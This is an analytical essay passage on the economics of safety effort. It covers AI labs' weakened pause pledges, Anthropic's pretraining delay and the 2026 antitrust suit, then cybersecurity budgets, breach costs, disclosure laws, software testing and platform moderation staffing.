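The race models predict that companies will abandon promises to pause alone as the prize gets closer, because pausing lets competitors get ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their commitments conditional on what competitors do.

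Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to Cravath (2026), a law firm, the company would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all relevant companies adopted them.

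The usual argument against pausing alone is that a company would lose its position without making the world safer. Fudan University summarises this reasoning in an account of one proposal for a collective pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei makes the further argument that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

In Gan's model, one company can reduce the risk by pausing alone. If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is about 27 percent of the reduction from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down if a company can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up in response to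 a small slowdown if the prize is small relative to what they would have anyway.

Competition is a much better excuse for refusing to pause than for skipping cheap safety work, because a company could lose its place among the leaders during a long pause but would not lose it by spending $600,000 on a test campaign.

The weakened pledges fit the race models but don't prove them right. A promise to pause is easy to make while a company's models are far from dangerous, and even a monopolist might regret it once keeping it would delay a profitable product. Companies that never intended to pause could also use competition as an excuse for weakening their pledges.

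### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

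Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment and related projects. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment.

At the invented $5 million a day used earlier, releasing the model six weeks late would cost Anthropic $210 million. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

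Anthropic's 14-day waiting period will probably do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI, since the company's other research continues during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the waiting period throughout takeoff, the group estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

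The 2 to 3 days measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic waited mainly to make its next model safer through six more weeks of security and alignment work, and the figure doesn't include that benefit. A short postponement could be well worth the money if it prevents the theft of a dangerous model.

A race model in which leaders have room for some caution can explain this six-week delay, which is shorter than the few months that may separate Anthropic from its closest rivals. The delay is inconsistent with a simple race model in which every company always cuts safety to the minimum. Anthropic's February policy likewise made unilateral delays depend on having a significant lead.

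Safety may also have commercial value for the company, which had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

### Why companies ask for common rules

Each team in the two-team race would double its expected payoff if both had to take every precaution. This gives companies a selfish reason to want rules that also bind their competitors. Discussing public calls for AI regulation, Bueno de Mesquita argues that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to keep up by sacrificing safety.

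In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that companies may have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

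Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. In the first, which Anthropic committed to on its own, a company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so they can check its safety practices. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Inspection matters because, as in a race between two teams, a company would gain the most by secretly speeding up while the others kept their promises.

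The companies haven't agreed to slow down together, and none has promised to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that their calls for a pause depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

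On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement under which each company sets up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The accord could reduce risk if it leads companies to do more safety work, but a company would gain as much as before from getting ahead of its competitors.

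### The antitrust suit

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors because such agreements often harm customers. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

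The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They also cite the July employee statement as an early sign. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

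Publicly agreeing with an essay seems much weaker than committing to train fewer models, but the suit shows why companies might hesitate to commit. A joint slowdown could leave subscribers with worse products for a while. Gan's model leaves out prices and the value of AI to customers, so it can't show that subscribers would be better off overall. Rivals could also use safety as a cover for an agreement that mainly protects their profits.

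Amodei anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the US government mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance already allows benefits and harms to be weighed case by case for some joint ventures and standard-setting, and suggests treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. Until the law is clearer, companies face less legal risk if they slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. But the race models predict that slowing down alone hurts a company the most and achieves the least.

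## Cybersecurity budgets, breaches and disclosure rules

AI companies have been choosing how much to spend on safety for only a few years, so their history offers few tests of these theories. Companies have faced a similar choice about cybersecurity for much longer. The choices are similar because cyberattacks are hard to predict, customers bear part of the damage, and outsiders can't easily tell how careful a company is.

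### Security's share of the IT budget

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys organisations in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health. Its latest report, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), put security at 9 percent of IT budgets in 2024, with a median security budget of €1.5 million. These budgets include staff and outsourcing as well as hardware and software. Of the 1,080 respondents, 83 percent worked for large organisations.

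The usual American benchmark is a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs) by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) covers 587 CISOs and gives an average share of 10.9 percent. RH-ISAC, an industry group for retailers and hotels, reports a much lower figure in its *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026).

| Year | ENISA (median) | IANS (average) | RH-ISAC (average) |
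|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1% | 9.9% | – |
| 2023 | 9.0% | 11.6% | – |
| 2024 | 9.0% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| 2025 | – | 10.9% | 5.8% |

Part of the European rise to 9 percent may come from a change in the survey sample. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, which reported the figure, covered 1,350 organisations and added sectors that a new EU law was about to regulate.

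American security budgets still grew by 4 percent on average in 2025, even though their share of IT spending fell. IANS attributes the fall to faster growth in other IT spending, such as AI and cloud services. But if the same companies had answered in both years, their IT budgets would have had to grow by about 14 percent to produce that fall. That seems high for companies whose core IT spending had recently grown by low single digits, so a change of respondents probably contributed too.

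The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for AI companies. Retailers spend about half as large a share of their IT budgets on security as the companies in the IANS survey do, but a slightly larger share of their revenue (0.75 percent against 0.69 percent). The retail averages also seem inconsistent with each other. If IT spending is 3.9 percent of revenue and security is 5.8 percent of IT spending, security should be 0.23 percent of revenue, not 0.75 percent. Averages across different firms don't have to multiply exactly, but a threefold gap suggests that a few unusual firms have a large influence on them.

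Large companies spend more on cybersecurity in total but less as a share of revenue. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that budgets in the 2026 IANS survey ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. Those budgets would be 1 percent of revenue at $100 million and 0.3 percent at $10 billion.

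### What a breach costs the company

These shares are modest partly because most breaches cost the affected company little. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, analysed about 12,000 reports of cyber incidents. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost of a breach at about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue. By comparison, businesses lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud, according to an estimate Romanosky cites in Security Magazine's *Cost of cyber incidents not large compared with other business losses*.

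In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security expert Bruce Schneier concludes that underspending on security and paying for the breaches often makes business sense. By Romanosky's figures, a typical company could even seem to spend too much if it expected only one $200,000 incident a year without protection, because the Gordon–Loeb bound would then limit its budget to about $74,000. But an unprotected company might suffer many incidents a year, and some could be far larger.

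Romanosky prefers the median because a few enormous breaches distort the average. In an interview with NetDiligence (2015), he contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars lost by companies such as Target and Home Depot with the small losses at most firms. The median shows what a typical breach costs, but a company setting a budget needs the average. If 99 companies lose $200,000 each and one loses $200 million, the median loss is $200,000 and the average is $2.2 million, so a company that plans for the median leaves out 91 percent of the expected loss.

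Romanosky counted the costs of investigating the breach, notifying customers, answering their questions, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits. Estimates that include disruption, lost customers and damage to the brand can be much higher. eWeek's *RAND insurance payout study hints at smaller average data breaches* cites one such estimate, of $150 million, from Deloitte & Touche.

None of these measures what customers lose. If a breach exposes 100,000 people and each spends $10 worth of time dealing with it, they lose $1 million in total. The typical company loses $200,000, which would be only a sixth of the combined harm.

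### What shareholders lose

Share prices reflect some costs that don't appear on invoices, such as the sales investors expect a company to lose after an attack. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compares the share returns of attacked US companies with the returns that market movements would predict. When hackers took personal financial information, the companies lost roughly 1 percent of their market value over the three days around the announcement, and this loss to shareholders was much larger than the direct cost of the attack.

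For a company worth $20 billion with annual revenue of $10 billion, 1 percent of market value is $200 million, while Romanosky's 0.4 percent of revenue is $40 million. A board that counts only the invoices from a breach could therefore underestimate its shareholders' loss by a factor of five.

The 2018 working paper *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* reports that attacks have little effect on companies when the attackers do not take consumers' financial information. Shareholders therefore have a stronger reason to want a company to protect card numbers than data such as private messages, even if leaked messages would hurt customers more. An AI company's investors may likewise react most to accidents that threaten sales.

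Kamiya and colleagues also offer a theory of why shares fall. If everyone already knew how much risk a company was taking, a successful attack would be bad luck and wouldn't change the company's reputation or its later policies. The large losses suggest that investors and customers learn something about that risk from an attack. This is the problem of hidden quality again, and a breach reveals some of what an inspection might have revealed earlier.

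### How security chiefs set their budgets

Few companies seem to keep buying safeguards until another dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of losses, as an optimising firm would. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed about 40 security executives and managers in industries including finance, health care and retail. Most said that senior management supported them and that their budgets had grown. They generally used published security frameworks (checklists of recommended practices) to help set priorities, and seldom calculated a financial return.

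A CISO can rank the checklist safeguards that a firm lacks by how much risk each would remove per dollar, and buy from the top. This is the order in which the economist's ideal firm would buy them, but the checklist doesn't show how much to spend in total.

Many companies decide how much to spend on security by looking at their competitors. IANS advertises its survey as a way for CISOs to compare themselves with peers and argue for more money. This is sensible for a manager who knows little about breach probabilities, since other companies may know more. But it can also keep a whole industry's spending too low, because every company can match an average that ignores harm to customers. AI companies would run the same risk if they compared the share of their spending that goes to safety.

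A shortage of skilled staff, rather than money, sometimes limits what companies can do about security. Some of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed had trouble hiring. The problem persists in Europe, where 76 percent of the organisations in ENISA's survey have difficulty attracting security staff.

*AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the IANS finding that ownership and financial performance are the most important organisational factors in budget growth. *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) reports that venture-backed companies raised their security budgets by 14 percent on average, compared with 1 percent at government bodies and nonprofits. Of the CISOs whose budgets shrank, 78 percent blamed companywide cost-cutting.

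Some of this fits the theory, because a fast-growing company has more to lose each year. Cost-cutting is harder to explain, because a bad quarter doesn't make a company less attractive to hackers. An optimising firm would therefore cut security only if it couldn't raise the cash.

### After a company's own breach, and after a rival's

In their working paper, Kamiya and colleagues find that after a successful attack, companies cut chief executives' bonuses, reduce the incentives for executives to take risks, and strengthen risk management. Attacks that exposed personal financial information also reduced companies' overall investment in the short run. The study measured governance, share prices and overall investment, not security budgets. Stronger risk management does not necessarily mean more security spending, because a board can set up a risk committee without hiring security engineers.

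Companies may also spend the extra money after a breach on repairing their image. Choi and Johnson (2019), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures*, compared US hospitals that had suffered a breach with similar ones that had not. A breach was associated with 64 percent higher advertising spending over the following year, although the margin of error was wide.

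A rival's breach seems to have less influence on budgets. In the 2026 IANS survey of 500 US security executives, 45 percent had received a budget increase. Hinton reports that 48 percent of these cited greater business or operational risk as a reason, and only 3 percent (about seven people) cited a major breach in their industry.

The 3 percent probably understates the effect. A CISO who sees a competitor's breach may tell the board that risk has increased, then select increased risk in the survey. A breach at one company could also have raised security budgets across the industry in an earlier year. But companies evidently don't treat every breach at a rival as a reason to spend more. Few companies publish their security budgets, so researchers usually have to measure the response through surveys or indirect signs such as pay and governance.

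### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft is an exception, because it has published a number for the effort that followed its breach. In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud, using a digital signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

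Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 with the help of detailed activity logs, which Microsoft gave only to customers who paid extra. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the logs for free.

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In January 2024 it disclosed a second intrusion, by Russian state hackers who had read the emails of some senior executives. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its report on the Chinese intrusion in April. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack, that its security culture was inadequate, and that it had given too little priority to security investment and risk management.

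In May 2024 Microsoft expanded the initiative and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals. By September it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. That was about 15 percent of its 228,000 employees, or 42 percent of the 81,000 who worked in product research and development. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, that effort would cost $6.8 billion a year.

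The increase was smaller than these totals, because some of the engineers would have worked on security anyway. Microsoft didn't publish a comparable figure for the year before the intrusion. The total of 34,000 also includes product engineers who fixed their own code without moving to a security department.

The case is still good evidence that a company can redirect a great deal of skilled labour within a year, but weaker evidence about what caused the change. The initiative followed the breach, but the expansion came after two intrusions, a scathing public report and the risk of losing government customers. Most companies that suffer a breach face only some of these pressures. Public investigations may also become rarer, since the US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

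The effect on security is also uncertain. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, through flaws that the company's first patches hadn't fully fixed. The initiative may still have improved security, but the number of engineers is a poor measure of how many attacks they prevented.

### Breach-notification laws

Since 2003, when California's law took effect, US states have required companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. These laws can reduce harm because companies may protect data better to avoid the expense and embarrassment of notifying their customers, and because people who receive a warning can watch their accounts or freeze their credit.

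Because US states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare changes in identity theft between states with and without a law in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*. Using identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

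The comparison accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends, but not for every other change that happened in a state at about the same time as its law. Many victims never report the crime, and a notification law could encourage more of them to report it, which would hide part of the law's benefit. The result is somewhat fragile, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

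The study measured identity theft rather than company spending, and it couldn't separate the effect of better security at companies from the effect of people freezing their credit. If credit freezes caused all of the reduction, identity theft would have fallen without any company spending more on protection.

Even so, such a law makes the company identify itself, which removes one obstacle victims face in court. AI companies could give similar notice when a coding agent deletes a customer's files or leaks its data. They would find it much harder to notify the victims of a fraudster who used a chatbot, because they seldom know who those victims are.

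### Publishing flaws to speed up patches

Public disclosure can also put pressure on software companies. When a researcher finds a security flaw, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States normally tells the vendor first and publishes the details after a delay, by default 45 days. This gives the vendor a deadline to fix the flaw, because attackers can read the published details too.

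In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to study how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that disclosing a flaw multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

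Suppose a vendor has a 2 percent chance each day of patching a flaw that remains secret. Half of such flaws would still be unpatched after about 34 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 5 percent, half would be patched within about 14 days.

This is a large response to a measure without fines or inspections. But the study measured how quickly vendors released patches, not how much they spent. A vendor could have hired more engineers or moved existing ones from undisclosed flaws to published ones. Faster patches also do not guarantee fewer attacks, because publishing a flaw helps attackers too.

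A patch is useful only after customers install it, so faster work by the vendor does little for those who wait months to do so. In ENISA's survey, 28 percent of organisations take more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, as do 51 percent of small and medium-sized ones.

### What NIS2 has changed so far

NIS2 is an EU directive that sets security and incident-reporting duties for organisations in critical sectors. Governments had to write it into national law by October 2024. The most important organisations face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €20 million, five times the €4 million it would lose in a breach that cost 0.4 percent of revenue.

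Fines on this scale may help explain why regulation matters so much to the organisations in ENISA's survey. When Philippou and colleagues asked these organisations what had driven their security investment over the past year, 70 percent named compliance with rules such as NIS2. No other reason exceeded 42 percent. In banking, which has had strict rules for longer, organisations named compliance about as often as other reasons.

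Budgets changed less than this answer suggests. Security's share of IT spending stayed at 9 percent in 2024, the year of the deadline, and the median budget rose modestly. Companies may have spent the money in advance, since the EU adopted the directive in December 2022 and the share rose in 2023. Most governments also missed the deadline, so many organisations weren't yet bound by national law. The rules may instead have mainly changed what companies bought, or given CISOs a better argument for money they already wanted.

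The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no comparison group of similar organisations outside the directive, and it relies on people's own accounts of why they spent money, not on evidence of what they would have spent without the law. In the 2024 edition, most organisations expected NIS2 to raise their budgets, but ENISA found that 34 percent of small and medium-sized ones couldn't ask for the extra money.

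Forty-five percent of organisations said their security investment had improved compliance, 41 percent said it had strengthened risk management, and 35 percent said it had made incident detection faster or more accurate. These are the respondents' own judgements. But 30 percent of organisations, and 63 percent of small and medium-sized ones, hadn't carried out any security assessment in the past year.

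Patching, which half of the organisations named as one of the hardest NIS2 requirements, may have become slower even as security's share of IT budgets rose. In ENISA's 2022 study, 56 percent of organisations said that patching took more than a month. In the 2025 edition, 63 percent said they needed a month or longer for critical patches on critical systems. The comparison is rough because the question changed and the newer sample covers more sectors. But the most common obstacle to meeting the directive's requirements was old systems that a hospital or power company can't easily take offline, and these take time to replace even with a larger security budget.

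## Software testing and safety staff at online platforms

Many of the flaws that companies are slow to patch are programming mistakes that more testing would have caught before release. Software companies have been deciding how much testing to do since the 1960s, so the theories have a longer record to explain.

### How much of the cost of software is testing

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, advised setting aside half of a project's schedule for testing. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that few of the projects he had examined planned for that much, but that in most of them testing took up half of the actual schedule.

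Surveys give lower figures. The World Quality Report, an annual survey of IT executives by the consultancy Capgemini and its partners, put testing and quality assurance at 35 percent of IT budgets in 2015 and 26 percent in 2017. Companies are unlikely to have cut a quarter of their testing in two years, so the drop probably reflects the survey more than any change in testing. IT budgets also cover much besides writing software, and few companies separately record the testing that programmers do as they write code. Testing's share can't be estimated much more precisely than a quarter to a half.

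Software users bear much of the cost of faults that testing misses. The research institute RTI estimated for NIST in 2002 that software faults cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, and that users bore more than half of this. It thought better testing could save about $22 billion. RTI extrapolated from a few industries, so the totals are rough, but it is plausible that software makers pay less than half of the cost of their faults.

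### Why companies ship first and repair later

Companies also have a good commercial reason to release software with known faults. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in patching afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers install it.

The more customers a software company has, the more it can gain by releasing early, because a patch costs the same to make however many people use it. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a company $3 million in lost sales, while releasing now would cost it an extra $1 million for patches and $1 million from annoyed customers. Releasing now would leave it $1 million ahead. With twice as many customers, the delay would cost $6 million and the annoyed customers $2 million, but the patches would still cost $1 million,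 so releasing now would leave it $3 million ahead. A carmaker doesn't get this advantage from size, because recalling twice as many cars costs twice as much.

Early release isn't necessarily bad for customers. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. With two competitors, the company whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better repairs. The conclusion is weaker when faults hurt people who never bought the software, since they gain nothing from its early release.

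Companies that run software on their own computers, as most chatbot makers do, can repair it without waiting for customers to install anything, though no patch can bring back deleted files or stolen messages. *Patching the Cloud* points out that these companies also bear a larger share of the cost of defects than sellers of installed software do.

### When a failure can kill

Fixing faults after release is an even worse plan for flight-control software, because the first sign of a fault could be a crash. US and European regulators accept the standard DO-178C, which sorts aircraft software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Software at the lowest level has no objectives to meet, software whose failure would have minor effects must meet 26, and software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71. For many of those 71, someone other than the author must do the checking.

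At the top level, testers must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software acts only when three conditions are all true, they need at least four tests, not just one success and one failure. One test has all three conditions true, and the other three each have a different one false.

The extra cost is smaller than this might suggest. COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000 and fitted to data from 161 projects, estimates that a project takes 26 percent more labour if a failure could kill someone than if it would cause moderate, easily recovered losses, and 54 percent more than if it would cause only slight inconvenience. These figures hold size and complexity constant, and flight software is often unusually complex, so the real gap is probably larger.

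Some organisations go much further. Charles Fishman reported in *Fast Company* in 1996 that the group behind the Space Shuttle's flight software had 260 people and spent $35 million a year on a program of 420,000 lines, or about $83 per line. The three most recent versions at the time had one known error each.

Aircraft makers can't sell an aircraft without certification, so they can't save money by skipping the tests. Makers of ordinary software rarely face such a rule, so how much they test depends much more on what customers notice and what a failure costs the company.

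### Meta's 40,000 people

Online platforms such as Facebook also fix problems after they appear, since most let users post before anyone has checked the post. Moderators do much of this work, removing fraud, threats and other forbidden content. Platforms sometimes publish how many people do this work, so outsiders can see when the number changed.

In November 2017, after Russia had used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election, the company said that 10,000 people worked on safety and security and that it would double those teams. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was spending so much on security that "it will impact our profitability," a remark published with its quarterly results (Facebook, 2017). CBS News' *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"* reports that he also called the changes good for business because users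 don't want fake news or bullying.

Facebook, now called Meta, has since given these figures:

| Date | People in safety and security | Spending since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 10,000 | – |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | More than $13 billion |
| January 2024 | About 40,000 | More than $20 billion |
| October 2024 | 40,000 | More than $50 billion |

The 2021 figures come from Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021). Zuckerberg (2024) gave the next figures to the US Senate, and a Meta official gave the last to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, 2024).

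The last two spending totals differ by $30 billion, though they were stated only nine months apart. Zuckerberg told the Senate that Meta had spent around $5 billion in the previous year, which is about 4 percent of its 2023 revenue of $135 billion. At that rate, nine months would add less than $4 billion, so the two totals can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Meta may have widened its definition, or somebody may have made a mistake.

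The headcounts have problems too. AdExchanger notes that some of the 10,000 safety workers were contractors, who weren't included in Facebook's total of 23,165 employees in 2017, so the share of employees working on safety was lower than the 43 percent these figures imply. The 40,000 also included contractors, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. That number was still 40,000 in 2024, after Meta had announced about 21,000 job cuts in two years, so it may be a publicity figure rather than an actual count.

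Still, an increase from 10,000 to 40,000 safety staff is too large to dismiss. Some of it came from growth, because Facebook's own workforce nearly tripled over the same period. The rest is consistent with a response to scandal. Congress was questioning Facebook's lawyers about Russian interference the week the company made its 2017 pledge, so it could have been trying to win back users, avoid new laws, or both.

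Facebook's 2021 announcement is weaker evidence that scandal raises safety effort. It came days after a newspaper reported that Facebook had failed to fix harms its own researchers had identified (Reuters, *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016*, 2021). Facebook could not have hired 30,000 people in a few days, so the scandal prompted it to publicize hiring it had already done.

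### X after the takeover

At X, formerly Twitter, the clearest cause of change is a new owner. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon cut around 80 percent of its staff. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later obtained figures on changes in safety staffing and summarised them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Staff | Reduction after the takeover |
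|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff worldwide | A third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly by X | More than half |
| Public policy staff worldwide | Almost 80% |

If the company shrank by 80 percent and its safety staff by only a third, safety's share of the workforce more than tripled. The increase may be smaller, because the safety figure could include contractors not counted in the company's total. Safety's share of staff can therefore rise sharply even as a company cuts safety staff.

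The 80 percent cut in engineers is the most revealing, because a company that wants software to replace its moderators needs people to build and maintain that software. X could have given some of this work to other engineers, but such a large cut looks more like a general reduction in costs than a plan to automate moderation.

In May 2024, X's EU policy lead, Anna Zizola, told a conference that the company's trust and safety department had assessed its move to automation and found automated tools "more effective" than human staff, according to Euronews (2024). She added that X had hired more people for its threat disruption team.

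Pressure from advertisers doesn't explain X's original cuts, because X lost most of its advertising revenue afterwards. That revenue fell from about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2022 to $710 million in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. If advertisers left partly because of weaker moderation, then under the theory of expected losses X had a reason to rebuild its safety teams, but it continued to cut them. One possible explanation is that its owner had other aims and was willing to accept the loss. Another is that X had less advertising revenue left to lose in a future scandal. X also supplies posts to Musk's AI company, xAI, which gives the platform value that doesn't depend on advertisers.

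### What the EU disclosures show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish reports on their moderation teams at least every six months. These reports make it possible to compare X and TikTok over several years.

| Period | X moderators, worldwide | TikTok moderators, EU |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 2,294 | 6,287 |
| 2024 | 1,849 | 6,354 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,059 | 3,674 |
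| First half of 2026 | – | 3,738 |

X's first and last figures come from Social Media Today, and its 2024 figure comes from the same site's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. TikTok's early figures come from Euronews (2024) and its recent ones from Social Media Today. The figure of 3,674 is inferred from Social Media Today's report that TikTok added 64 moderators in early 2026.

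X lost 54 percent of its moderators in about two years, and TikTok lost 41 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The two companies' counts shouldn't be compared, because X's includes people who work on posts from anywhere in the world and TikTok's leaves out some of the people who protect its EU users. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that moderators outside the EU handle languages such as English, Spanish and Portuguese.

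A total can also hide large gaps in language coverage. In one edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report*, 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators had English as their primary language and one had Italian. The same report breaks the team down by years of experience, but those numbers add up to 1,329, which is 54 more than the total, and X doesn't explain the difference.

The disclosures revealed the cuts but didn't stop them. In May 2024 the European Commission asked X to explain why it had cut its moderators by almost 20 percent and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7 (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*). X's team then shrank by another 43 percent. EU law requires platforms to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify how many moderators they must employ, so X could defend the cuts by arguing that its software produced better results.

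TikTok has a stronger case for automation than X does. It gained 9 million EU users in the first half of 2026, so a collapsing business there doesn't explain its moderator cuts. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1 percent of them without human review, while about 6 million removals involved a person. Users would want to know how many harmful videos stayed up, but the figures don't show that.

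### Less effort or cheaper effort

Suppose a platform has 10,000 moderators who cost $25,000 a year each, or $250 million in total. It dismisses half of them and buys software for $50 million that does their work equally well. Its spending falls to $175 million, and its users are as safe as before. A second platform with the same staff also dismisses half its moderators, so both now report 5,000, but it stops enforcing half its rules instead of buying software. Its spending falls to $125 million, and its users see more abuse.

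Meta has done some of each. In January 2025 it loosened several of its rules and concentrated its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, to make fewer mistakes. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* reports that the organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that content moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74 percent that year as a result of such changes. Meta was choosing to remove less, since a cheaper way of removing the same posts would have left the number of removals unchanged.

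Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation companies as AI systems took over more of the work. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently beaten existing methods.

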